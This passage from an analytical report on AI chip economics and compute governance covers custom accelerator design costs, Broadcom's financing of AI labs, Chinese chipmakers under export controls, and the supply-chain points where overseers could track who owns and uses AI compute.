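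Shared masks are more useful for prototypes. A firm could test its riskiest circuits on a small die for a few million dollars before paying for the full chip. If that raised the chance of success from 50% to 70%, the break-even volume for a $300 million design would fall from 50,000 chips to about 36,000, again assuming a chip with 80% of a merchant chip's performance. These probabilities are illustrative, but they suggest the better odds would be worth more than any saving on production masks.

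The start-up Taalas builds a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) into the chip's wiring. It claims that only a few mask layers have to change for each new model. Replacing three masks in a set of 60, all priced equally, would cost about $500,000 for a $10 million set at 7nm, or $2 million for a $40 million set at 3nm. Taalas would spread the cost of the rest of the design over all its customers, so a company could order a chip for its own model for far less than the usual NRE.

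Taalas's chips, which have a model's parameters built into the wiring, would be a serious exception to the rule that custom chips are only for the largest buyers, but they suit small, stable models best. Dies that hold different parameters need different masks. If one die held 10 billion parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need 100 different dies, and at $500,000 for each die's masks, the total would be $50 million. The owner would have to spend that again to replace the model. The chips also couldn't train a model from scratch, because training keeps changing the parameters.

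### What AI saved on Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up the design of a large accelerator. OpenAI credits close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and its own AI models for getting the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The models explored ways of building the circuits and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying them. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI also says that AI assistance reduced the area of the chip's matrix engine by 10% and of another group of arithmetic units by 8%.

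It is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI. Broadcom had worked on seven generations of Google's TPU, and presumably brought methods and circuits that a less experienced partner would have had to develop. OpenAI also had no older products to stay compatible with. The area savings let OpenAI fit more arithmetic on each die, which reduces the recurring cost of computing but not the NRE.

OpenAI has not published what the design cost. Shan and colleagues say only that the company "spent a bunch of money". A shorter schedule isn't necessarily cheaper, since 200 engineers working for two years cost the same $180 million as 400 working for one. AI lowers the design cost only if it cuts the total hours of work by enough to save more money than the AI costs to run.

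The middle estimate of $300 million gives a rough idea of the possible saving.

| Component ($ million) | No saving | AI does half the engineering | AI does nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 180 | 90 | 18 |
| Masks | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Partial second tape-out | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Licences, design software, package design and prototypes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **300** | **210** | **138** |

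Even with no engineers, the design would cost $120 million. AI can do little to lower the price of masks, which depends on the foundry's equipment and the number of layers. It might replace some licensed blocks, but a new interface could force another tape-out, so a buyer may prefer one that has already worked in other chips. Spending on design software could rise, because an AI that tries thousands of layouts runs the tools far more often than a person does.

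Better verification could make a second tape-out less likely. But OpenAI has gone ahead with a second version of Jalapeño even though the first one works. Shan and colleagues report that the second version was being manufactured in August 2026 and delivers about 25% more performance per watt. If AI makes each improvement easier to design, firms might therefore make more versions of a chip and spend more on masks.

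AI may save more on software. According to OpenAI, its engineers used its Codex coding tool to get three open-weight models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months, although none had been in the original plan. In selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Going by Reuters' figures, software and peripherals can add $500 million to a large programme. If AI halved that, it would save $250 million, more than the whole engineering bill in the table. A newcomer might get much of this benefit too, since Shan and colleagues say OpenAI plans to offer business customers the version of Codex it used.

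The time saved may be worth more than any of these savings. If merchant chips improve by 60% a year, as in the earlier example of a late chip, a custom chip that would do 0.8 of a merchant chip's work on time would do only 0.56 if it were nine months late. At the same illustrative prices, a $300 million design would then need about 62,000 chips to break even instead of 25,000. Finishing nine months sooner therefore lowers the break-even volume as much as cutting the NRE to about $120 million, which is the cost without any engineers.

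AI could therefore bring in new buyers mainly by reducing the risk that their chips are obsolete when they arrive. Microsoft's delayed Maia 200 shows that even a rich company faces this risk.

### When a supplier pays

A design partner could pay the NRE and recover it through a higher price per chip. Suppose it pays for a $300 million design and adds $3,000 to the price of each chip. A buyer that would have saved $12,000 per chip now saves $9,000, but it saves from the first chip because it has no fixed cost to recover. The partner recovers its money after 100,000 chips. If the buyer stops at 50,000, the partner loses $150 million.

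The partner would therefore want a minimum order, or would make the offer only to customers it expected to grow. The threshold would still exist, but it would depend on how much the partner expected a customer to buy rather than on the customer's current bill. That would mainly help fast-growing companies that are short of cash.

Suppliers take on some of this risk. In its report for the quarter to 3 May 2026, Broadcom (2026) warns investors that it often has to incur significant expenses to win semiconductor business. It doesn't say how much of its customers' design costs it absorbs. The large financing deals it has announced are for buying finished hardware.

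In June, Broadcom (2026) announced a financing platform with Apollo and Blackstone, intended to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. The platform's first deal was a $35 billion one for Anthropic. Broadcom's quarterly report almost certainly describes this deal, though it doesn't name the customer. An investor took over agreements to buy racks of accelerators and lease them to the customer, and Broadcom guaranteed the customer's lease payments over five years, up to $29 billion. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold.

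Two larger arrangements have since become public. In one, Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of Anthropic's five-year commitment for leasing TPUs, according to *报道：博通同意向Anthropic提供最高420亿美元贷款，用于租赁自家的芯片* (龙, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report on Anthropic's share prospectus. The debt can convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic warns in the prospectus of potential conflicts of interest because it would depend on Broadcom for both hardware and money, as *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) also reports.

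The other arrangement is a $63 billion transaction that Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced on 26 October. A new company will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom is supporting the hardware's resale value, up to the amount of the loans that have first claim on it. An overseer would have another party to track, because the company that owns the chips will have neither commissioned them nor run AI models on them.

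These deals show that Broadcom could pay for a customer's chip design, though none shows that it has. Its $29 billion guarantee is 58 times the cost of a $500 million design, so for a favoured customer the NRE would be a minor part of Broadcom's risk.

But Broadcom can't do this for many customers. It had $19.6 billion in cash and $66.7 billion of debt in early May, so the June guarantee alone was larger than its cash. According to SiliconANGLE, its chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, described the policy as helping "two of our most strategic customers", the leading AI labs. Those labs could already afford a chip design. A smaller design partner such as Alchip, which had revenue of $992 million in 2025, could hardly risk $300 million on one customer.

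Supplier finance can also make custom chips less attractive. Nvidia backs its customers financially too, and Jay Goldberg, an analyst whom 龙 quotes, thinks Broadcom had to follow its example. A company has less reason to design its own chips if it can lease merchant chips on easy terms, or if it can lease another firm's custom chips, as Anthropic does with Google's TPUs.

### How many more buyers could there be?

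If a custom chip saves a firm 30% of its computing bill for three years, as assumed earlier, the firm breaks even when its yearly bill is the NRE divided by 0.9. The next table shows this break-even bill if the NRE falls by half or by nine-tenths.

| Original NRE | Break-even bill at full NRE | NRE cut by half | NRE cut by nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $111 million a year | $56 million | $11 million |
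| $300 million | $333 million a year | $167 million | $33 million |
| $500 million | $556 million a year | $278 million | $56 million |

The break-even volume falls in proportion to the design cost. For a chip that costs $500 million to design and has 0.8 of a merchant chip's performance, halving the design cost lowers the break-even volume from about 42,000 chips to 21,000, and cutting the design cost to a tenth lowers it to 4,200.

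The cost of designing a custom chip could plausibly fall by half within a few years. If AI did half the engineering and reused chiplets saved another $60 million, the middle estimate would drop from $300 million to $150 million. A 90% reduction isn't plausible for a large new 3nm chip, because the masks alone would cost more than $30 million. To spend that little, a buyer would have to use an older node, change only a few layers of someone else's chip, or find a supplier willing to pay.

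The effect on the number of potential buyers depends on how many companies have computing bills just below the current threshold, and nobody publishes that number. Firm sizes often follow a pattern in which halving the threshold doubles the number of firms above it. If 30 companies spend more than $556 million a year, in line with the earlier guess of a few dozen, this pattern would give 60 potential buyers after a cut of half and 300 after a cut of nine-tenths. Anthropic reports just over 1,000 customers that each spend more than $1 million a year, and a curve through that number and the 30 gives a slower increase, to about 45 and 110 buyers. This second estimate is probably too low because it counts the customers of only one AI company.

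| | Full NRE | NRE cut by half | NRE cut by nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential buyers | 30 | 45–60 | 110–300 |

Far fewer firms would order a chip, because most of the other obstacles would remain. If design became cheaper because AI did much of the engineers' work, the shortage of engineers would ease. But a firm that wanted 4,200 chips would still have to persuade TSMC to give it advanced packaging capacity for about 200 wafers while much larger customers were waiting.

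The new buyers would also be small. On the same two assumptions about the sizes of firms, companies with computing bills between $56 million and $556 million would together spend roughly $13 billion to $38 billion a year on computing. Even the higher figure is less than 6% of the almost $700 billion that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest in 2026. An overseer could miss all of these smaller companies and still see most of the total capacity, but a complete list of companies able to order an AI chip would be several times as long.

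## Does the argument hold for buyers backed by a state?

The break-even formula assumes a buyer that could purchase Nvidia's chips instead and wants to spend less. A government may not need its money back, and a company barred by export controls from buying merchant chips has few alternatives. Either could sensibly commission a chip that an American cloud company would reject as too expensive. China is the main test, because it has many accelerator designers, a government that supports them and only limited legal access to Nvidia's chips.

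### When there is no merchant price to beat

In the formula *N* = *F* / (*rP* − *c*), *P* is the price of the merchant chip the buyer would otherwise use. For a company that can't buy one legally, *P* is whatever a smuggler charges. If it can't get one at all, the custom chip only has to be worth more than leaving the work undone. Epoch AI cites street prices of $35,000 to $69,000 for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, though it doubts the top of the range is typical.

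The table shows how a buyer's situation changes the threshold for a $300 million design, assuming each custom chip costs $12,000 to make and does half the work of a merchant chip.

| Buyer's situation | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| Can buy merchant chips for $30,000 | 100,000 |
| Has to pay $69,000 | 13,300 |
| Can buy for $30,000, but the state pays 90% of the NRE | 10,000 |
| The state pays all of the NRE | None |

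Even in the last case, each chip has to be worth more than it costs to make, but a state could remove that condition too by subsidising production. A state might also want very few chips. If a military laboratory ordered 2,000 chips of a $75 million design, the design would add $37,500 to the cost of each. That would be absurd for a cloud company, but $75 million is a small item in a large defence budget.

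Chinese buyers seem willing to pay more when they have fewer alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, sold its Siyuan 590 for an average of about $6,400 in 2024 and $8,500 in 2025. The chip has roughly 26% of an H100's 8-bit performance. At the prices Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, that much performance would have cost about $7,300 in 2024 and $6,700 in 2025. Cambricon's customers therefore paid 13% less than Nvidia's price for the same performance in 2024 and 28% more in 2025.

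The United States banned sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, in April 2025, which probably explains much of the change. The end of a discount for Cambricon's first large customer may explain some of it. For inference, the premium is also smaller than it looks, because the Siyuan 590 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, as much as an H100.

### Chinese designers in 2026

At least seven Chinese companies design AI accelerators: Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Alibaba and Baidu. Including ByteDance, a Broadcom customer, would make it eight. About as many companies are known to commission custom chips in the rest of the world, but the Chinese companies produce far less computing power.

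Most Chinese companies that design AI chips sell them to other companies. Alibaba and Baidu are the closest equivalents to Google and Amazon, because they run large clouds where they can install their own chips. Huawei sells its Ascend chips widely and is projected to have about 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026 (Hart, 2026, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*).

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025, which Epoch AI compiled, conflict badly:

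| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | | about 300,000 | |
| US Commerce Department | | | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis because its work is the most detailed. Epoch AI suggests the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

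Cambricon's numbers are more reliable because the company publishes them. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 to the Siyuan 590, up from 25,000 in 2024. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the Siyuan 590 on a process comparable to TSMC's 7nm. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690.

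Biren is much smaller. Hart reports that Biren's revenue was $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 2,000% more than a year earlier. The earlier figure was therefore only about $9 million, roughly an eighth of the $75 million that a low-budget 7nm design can cost. Investors must have funded Biren until then, as they fund many American start-ups.

It is hard to establish how much the Chinese state pays towards chip design. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes government subsidies for chipmakers and rules that favour domestic chips. In its scenarios for Nvidia exports, it assumes that Beijing would contribute up to $15 billion towards Chinese companies' computing. That is an assumption about purchases rather than a record of design spending, but $15 billion would pay for 200 designs at $75 million each.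 Design cost would not be much of an obstacle for a government prepared to spend on that scale.

### Wafers and memory

Manufacturing is a much bigger obstacle. In December 2025, IFP estimated that China's output of AI chips would be 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. It blamed a shortage of capacity to make advanced processor dies and high-bandwidth memory.

Epoch AI's figures imply a somewhat higher share for 2025. Epoch estimates that Huawei's chips that year had the computing power of 530,000 H100s. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and each is worth about 2.5 H100s, for a total of about 7.5 million H100s. Huawei's chips therefore had about 7% of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell shipments, and the share would be lower if the total included chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

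The gap probably comes from what counts as Chinese production. Each Ascend 910C contains two processor dies, so by Epoch AI's estimates Huawei's chips for 2024 and 2025 needed about 1.9 million dies. Huawei reportedly obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC through Sophgo, enough for all of those chips. SMIC made some of the dies, but the number of Ascends Huawei sold is a poor measure of how many China can manufacture.

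As that stock runs out, Huawei depends more on SMIC. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's production of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. World AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so China's share could stay much the same. If 40% of SMIC's large dies worked, compared with the 65% assumed earlier for TSMC, SMIC would also need about 60% more wafers than TSMC to make the same number of chips.

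Memory may be the tighter limit. Downing reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei ships its own without naming the source. If Cambricon made 500,000 chips with 80 GB each, it would need 40 million GB. At $15 per gigabyte, that is less than 2% of the 2025 world market, and a Korean manufacturer could easily supply it if export controls allowed. Chinese AI chip prices rose by as much as 50% in two months in 2026 as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

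One more Chinese designer therefore adds very little computing power. It would compete with Huawei and Cambricon for the same wafers and memory.

### The January 2026 rule on H200 exports

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for these exports, but now considers applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second.

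The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them
- shipments of the product to China will be no more than 50% of those to American customers
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access
- an independent American laboratory will test samples before export.

The rule covers only exports from the United States of chips that were already on sale there. A Chinese company still can't use the rule to have TSMC manufacture its own design. The company can buy a merchant chip from Nvidia or AMD, or design its own for a Chinese foundry to make.

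In principle, this means Chinese designers have to compete with Nvidia on price. IFP estimated that the H200 had 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 16% more per dollar. If Nvidia passed the whole 25% fee on to customers, the 910C would have about 8% more processing power per dollar than the H200, and the H200's advantage in memory bandwidth per dollar would shrink from 32% to 6%. Many buyers would still prefer Nvidia because Huawei's software is less reliable. Competition from Nvidia would make it harder for a protected designer to sell a mediocre chip at a high price.

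Few H200s reached China. BIS approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to export (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). If they had all been H200s, they would have provided nearly 1.6 times the computing power of Huawei's and Cambricon's chips from 2025. But the records, from December 2025 to May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

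Beijing was part of the reason. By August it was licensing H200 imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. This is hard to reconcile with the American rule, under which BIS still presumes it will refuse exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but US export controls treat it as part of China.

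Then in November Nvidia stopped the shipments. According to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter. At $22,000 to $30,000 each, that would be roughly 80,000 to 110,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. Colette Kress, then acting chief executive, announced the decision in the same week the US government published its new rules on remote access.

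A company that starts designing a chip now will need it in about two years. It can hardly count on buying H200s instead, because both governments restrict the supply and Nvidia stopped deliveries within months of starting them. So the January rule probably did little to weaken the incentive to design chips domestically.

### Does restriction speed up Chinese design?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang long argued that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler made a similar case for the January rule, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

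Cambricon is good evidence that export controls help Chinese chip designers. Its revenue from data centre chips rose from 1.17 billion yuan in 2024 to 6.48 billion (about $940 million) in 2025. One customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue in 2024, but four new large buyers entered its top five in 2025. A company with that much revenue can pay for a 7nm design without help from the state. Export controls kept Nvidia out, which gave Cambricon enough sales volume to spread its NRE costs.

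Huawei also seems to be moving faster. At the end of 2025 it didn't plan to have a chip comparable to the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 it brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, 2026). Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). That is plausible, but Nvidia could sell so little there that outselling it was not hard.

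IFP argues instead that Nvidia's sales would add to Chinese computing power without replacing domestic production, because China can't make enough chips to meet demand. It also expects Beijing to keep supporting its own designers whatever Washington does. Chinese regulators themselves banned H20 imports in 2025, which suggests that American restrictions are only part of the reason for the domestic boom. IFP estimates that the United States would produce 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. Unlimited H200 sales could cut this advantage to less than seven times, and possibly to near parity.

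IFP has the better case for the next year or two. Restriction has brought designers customers and money, but not a source of high-bandwidth memory. Over a longer period, it is harder to tell which case is better, because revenue from scarce chips gives Chinese foundries and memory makers a reason to expand. Faster design would matter much more once they had expanded.

### State support in allied countries

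State support is less of a problem when the designer still uses an allied foundry. If the Japanese government paid for a Fujitsu accelerator, or a European government paid for a Mistral chip, the buyer could order far fewer than 100,000 units, but TSMC or Samsung would still receive the layout and count the wafers. The same would be true of a designer in India or the Gulf if it had no foundry of its own. An overseer could find such a chip through the foundry order, but not by looking for companies with large computing bills.

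### What remains of the argument in China

Designing an accelerator still costs a great deal in China, though 7nm designs are cheaper than 3nm ones. But Chinese companies don't have to recover that cost by undercutting Nvidia, and the number of designers isn't especially small. Most are easy to identify, since they publish accounts or announce their products years ahead, but neither the United States nor its allies can make SMIC or Huawei open their records.

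How much this gap matters depends on what oversight is for. If IFP is right about production, an overseer who missed every domestically made Chinese chip in 2026 would miss only a few percent of the world's new computing power. That could still be enough to train a very large model. A Chinese developer using 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, assuming 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip and 30% utilisation. That is 18 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

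Outsiders can still learn something from published accounts. Cambricon's annual report for 2025 gives the number of chips it made (127,673) as well as the number it sold, which is more than Google discloses about its TPUs. But the highest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is four times the lowest, even though Huawei is the most closely studied Chinese designer.

American export licences also reveal a little about buyers. An applicant under the January rule has to list remote users based in China and several other countries. The published records show that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The November rule could add information about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, because its licensing threshold is equivalent to only about 760 H200s. But these licences cover American chips, so a Chinese company that ran only Ascends in its own data centres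 would not appear in them.

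## What would oversight of chip buyers miss, and what would catch it?

An overseer who tracked only custom chip orders would miss merchant chips, mostly Nvidia's, which provide about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Chinese-made chips are only a small part of what the overseer would miss. Custom chips provide the rest of the world's AI computing power, but much of their share goes to companies that didn't order the chips. To see who has computing power and who is using it, an overseer would have to combine several sets of records. The most useful are probably those of the firms that package chips and the data centres that run them.

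### How much computing power comes from custom chips?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's Ironwood chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

| Designer | Type | H100-equivalents sold by end of 2025 | Share |
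|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Merchant | over 13 million | over 66% |
| Google | Custom | almost 4 million | about 20% |
| Amazon | Custom | about 0.9 million | about 5% |
| Huawei | Merchant | about 0.7 million | about 4% |
| AMD and others | Mostly merchant | about 1 million | about 5% |

Google's figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Amazon's is its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips multiplied by 0.67, the value of each chip in Epoch AI's data. Huawei's combines 2024 and 2025, and the last row is the remainder.

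Custom chips therefore make up about 25% of the total, or 20% to 27% given the uncertainty about Google. The true share is slightly higher, because Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's chips, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. The measure also ignores memory speed, which matters a great deal for inference. A better measure might move the custom share by several points, but merchant chips would still provide most of the capacity.

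Custom chips' share of AI computing capacity may be rising. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Worldwide sales of AI chips were equivalent to about 4 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025 and have been doubling every nine months, which suggests about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026. TPUs would then be a quarter of that quarter's new capacity, compared with a fifth of all capacity sold by the end of 2025. But the same calculation gives only 16% for the second quarter of 2026, so this is weak evidence of a trend. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, with custom shipments growing by 44.6% that year and merchant GPU shipments by 16.1%. If both kept growing at those rates, custom chips would pass half of shipments in about 2030.

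An overseer could see much more by asking the same companies about all the AI chips they own. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are the world's four largest owners of AI computing power. Together with Oracle, they held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Oracle owns less than Meta, which has under 12%, so the four companies without Oracle own at least 59%. But this approach means choosing companies by how much computing power they own, which would also include Oracle, which has no known chip of its own.

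### The users behind the orders

Owning AI chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Main source | Own custom chip in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | No |
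| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from Google and Amazon | No |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, with some rented | Yes |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Its own data centres | No |

The three developers without a custom chip in service used 58% of the total. OpenAI was probably the largest user, although its range overlaps DeepMind's. By then, an overseer with access to design contracts would have learned from them about OpenAI's chip project, but not about the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was already using.

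Anthropic has arranged for gigawatts of computing capacity on other firms' custom chips. Its October 2025 deal with Google for up to a million TPUs was to bring well over a gigawatt online in 2026, according to Google Cloud (2025). The two companies expanded the arrangement in April 2026, and City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* puts the new capacity at roughly 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. According to Google Cloud (2026), some of it will come through Google's cloud services and some as TPUs supplied through Broadcom. An overseer who looked only at Google's cloud contracts would miss the TPUs supplied through Broadcom.

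Anthropic also uses Amazon's chips. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus held Trainium2 chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about 740,000 chips, more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the time. Anthropic and Amazon aimed to have a gigawatt of Trainium capacity online in 2026. OpenAI also signed a deal with Amazon in February 2026, so some of its models may run on Trainium too.

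Users can also change after the chips are installed. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre for itself, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic. *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) puts the price of the SpaceX arrangement at $1.25 billion a month. The chips didn't move, but anyone relying on the original purchase records would now identify the wrong developer. Anthropic still had no chip of its own by the third quarter of 2026, when it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

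Chip orders can reveal a large deal before anyone announces it, though. SemiAnalysis says that in early August 2025 it told clients about a huge increase in TPU orders for 2026 and about Google's plan to sell TPU systems to outside customers. In early September it named Anthropic as one of those customers, with demand for at least a million chips. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October. This is the newsletter's own account, but it fits the general pattern that order quantities become visible in the supply chain before customers' names do.

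Meta has its own chip and also rents Google's. Tom's Hardware reports that TPUs already run in Meta's own data centers (*Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, Meta was close to a five-year lease of about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a venture backed by Blackstone and Google's parent Alphabet. 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026) adds that the lease would take about 75% of the capacity Crux plans to rent out in 2027, and that Meta was also negotiating a separate TPU deal with Google Cloud. The companies had not signed either deal, and the terms could still change.

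Meta is also exploring a business renting out its spare computing power, and in July Anthropic was in early talks to become a customer. Meta could therefore end up ordering chips from Broadcom, renting chips that Google designed, and letting Anthropic use some of its capacity.

### Training, inference and recommendations

A large order doesn't always mean that a company is training a frontier model, even if it keeps all the chips. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems, which choose what to show each user. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta divided its computing power roughly equally between frontier AI and recommendations, though the balance has probably moved towards frontier AI since then.

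Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how much capacity goes to frontier training. The five developers in the table used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the perhaps 16 million running worldwide, allowing three months for installation. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to inference. If the other four were similar, the five used 19% of world capacity for research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training computing went to experiments instead of final training runs. If that was still true, and true of the other four, final runs of their frontier models used less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

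The type of chip is a clue to its purpose. A full system of Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, has nearly three times the computing power of its predecessor, Ironwood, according to GO Markets. A large order for the 8t would be much better evidence of a planned training run than an order for its inference counterpart, the 8i. But inference chips can help with training too. In reinforcement learning, for example, they can run the model to generate many answers, and the developer's software then adjusts the model according to how good those answers are.

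It is safest to treat a chip order as an upper limit on what the buyer could train, because a company that buys chips for recommendations can often use them for something else later if it has the software. An overseer may also care about inference capacity, which determines how many copies of a dangerous model a company could run. An order for a million inference chips would then be highly relevant even if nobody ever trained a model on them.

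### Six places to look

The table compares custom chip orders with five other control points. The shares are for capacity sold by the end of 2025, and some are rough estimates.

| Control point | Main actors | Share of computing power | Advance notice | Jurisdiction | What an overseer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning firm (custom orders) | 5 | About 25% | About 2 years | United States | Owner, design, planned volume |
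| Lithography supplier | 1 (ASML) | Nearly all | Years | Netherlands | Which factories can make leading-edge chips |
| Foundry and packager | 2 (TSMC and Samsung) | About 95% | 2 months to a year | Taiwan, South Korea | Type and number of chips, who placed the order |
| Memory maker | 3 | Nearly all | 2–4 months, or more for bookings | South Korea, United States | Amount of memory, who bought it |
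| Merchant vendor | 2 (Nvidia and AMD) | About 70% | Months | United States | First buyer, model, quantity |
| Data centre or cloud | 5 large owners, many small ones | 71% for the largest five | 1–2 years for a building, little for a job | Mostly United States | Location, user, sometimes the type of work |

Tracking **lithography** machines gives the earliest warning but the least detail. ASML knows where its machines are, but a factory can use the same machine to print phone chips one month and AI chips the next. ASML's records would be most useful for finding a new factory that could make advanced chips outside the existing system.

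**Foundries and packagers** offer the best coverage of any point where chips can be counted, because TSMC makes both custom and merchant chips. The main weakness is that they may know only the design partner, not the chips' owner.

**Memory** is hard to convert into a number of chips because the amount per chip varies by design. An H100 has 80 GB and the newer B300 has 288 GB, so a million gigabytes is enough for 12,500 H100s or about 3,500 B300s. An overseer needs to know which design the memory went into, and the memory maker may not know, so its records are better for checking other companies' reports than for replacing them.

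Overseeing **merchant vendors** would fill the biggest gap left by overseeing only custom orders, since Nvidia alone has two-thirds of the capacity. Epoch AI attributes around half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025 to the five largest American data centre companies. The rest comes from a more varied group. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell many of the servers, so Nvidia often knows the first buyer but not the final one.

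**Data centres and clouds** are the only control point in the table that can identify users directly. Cloud companies already record each customer's hours of use, type of chip, power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use, but notes that it misses companies running their own hardware and doesn't combine a customer's use across several clouds.

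Software may also be able to identify what a customer is doing. In tests that the same paper cites, classifiers used signals such as power use and memory traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Many of the jobs they flag could still be something else if training is uncommon. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time for both kinds of job. It would flag 95 training runs and 45 other jobs, so about a third of the flagged jobs would not be training. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

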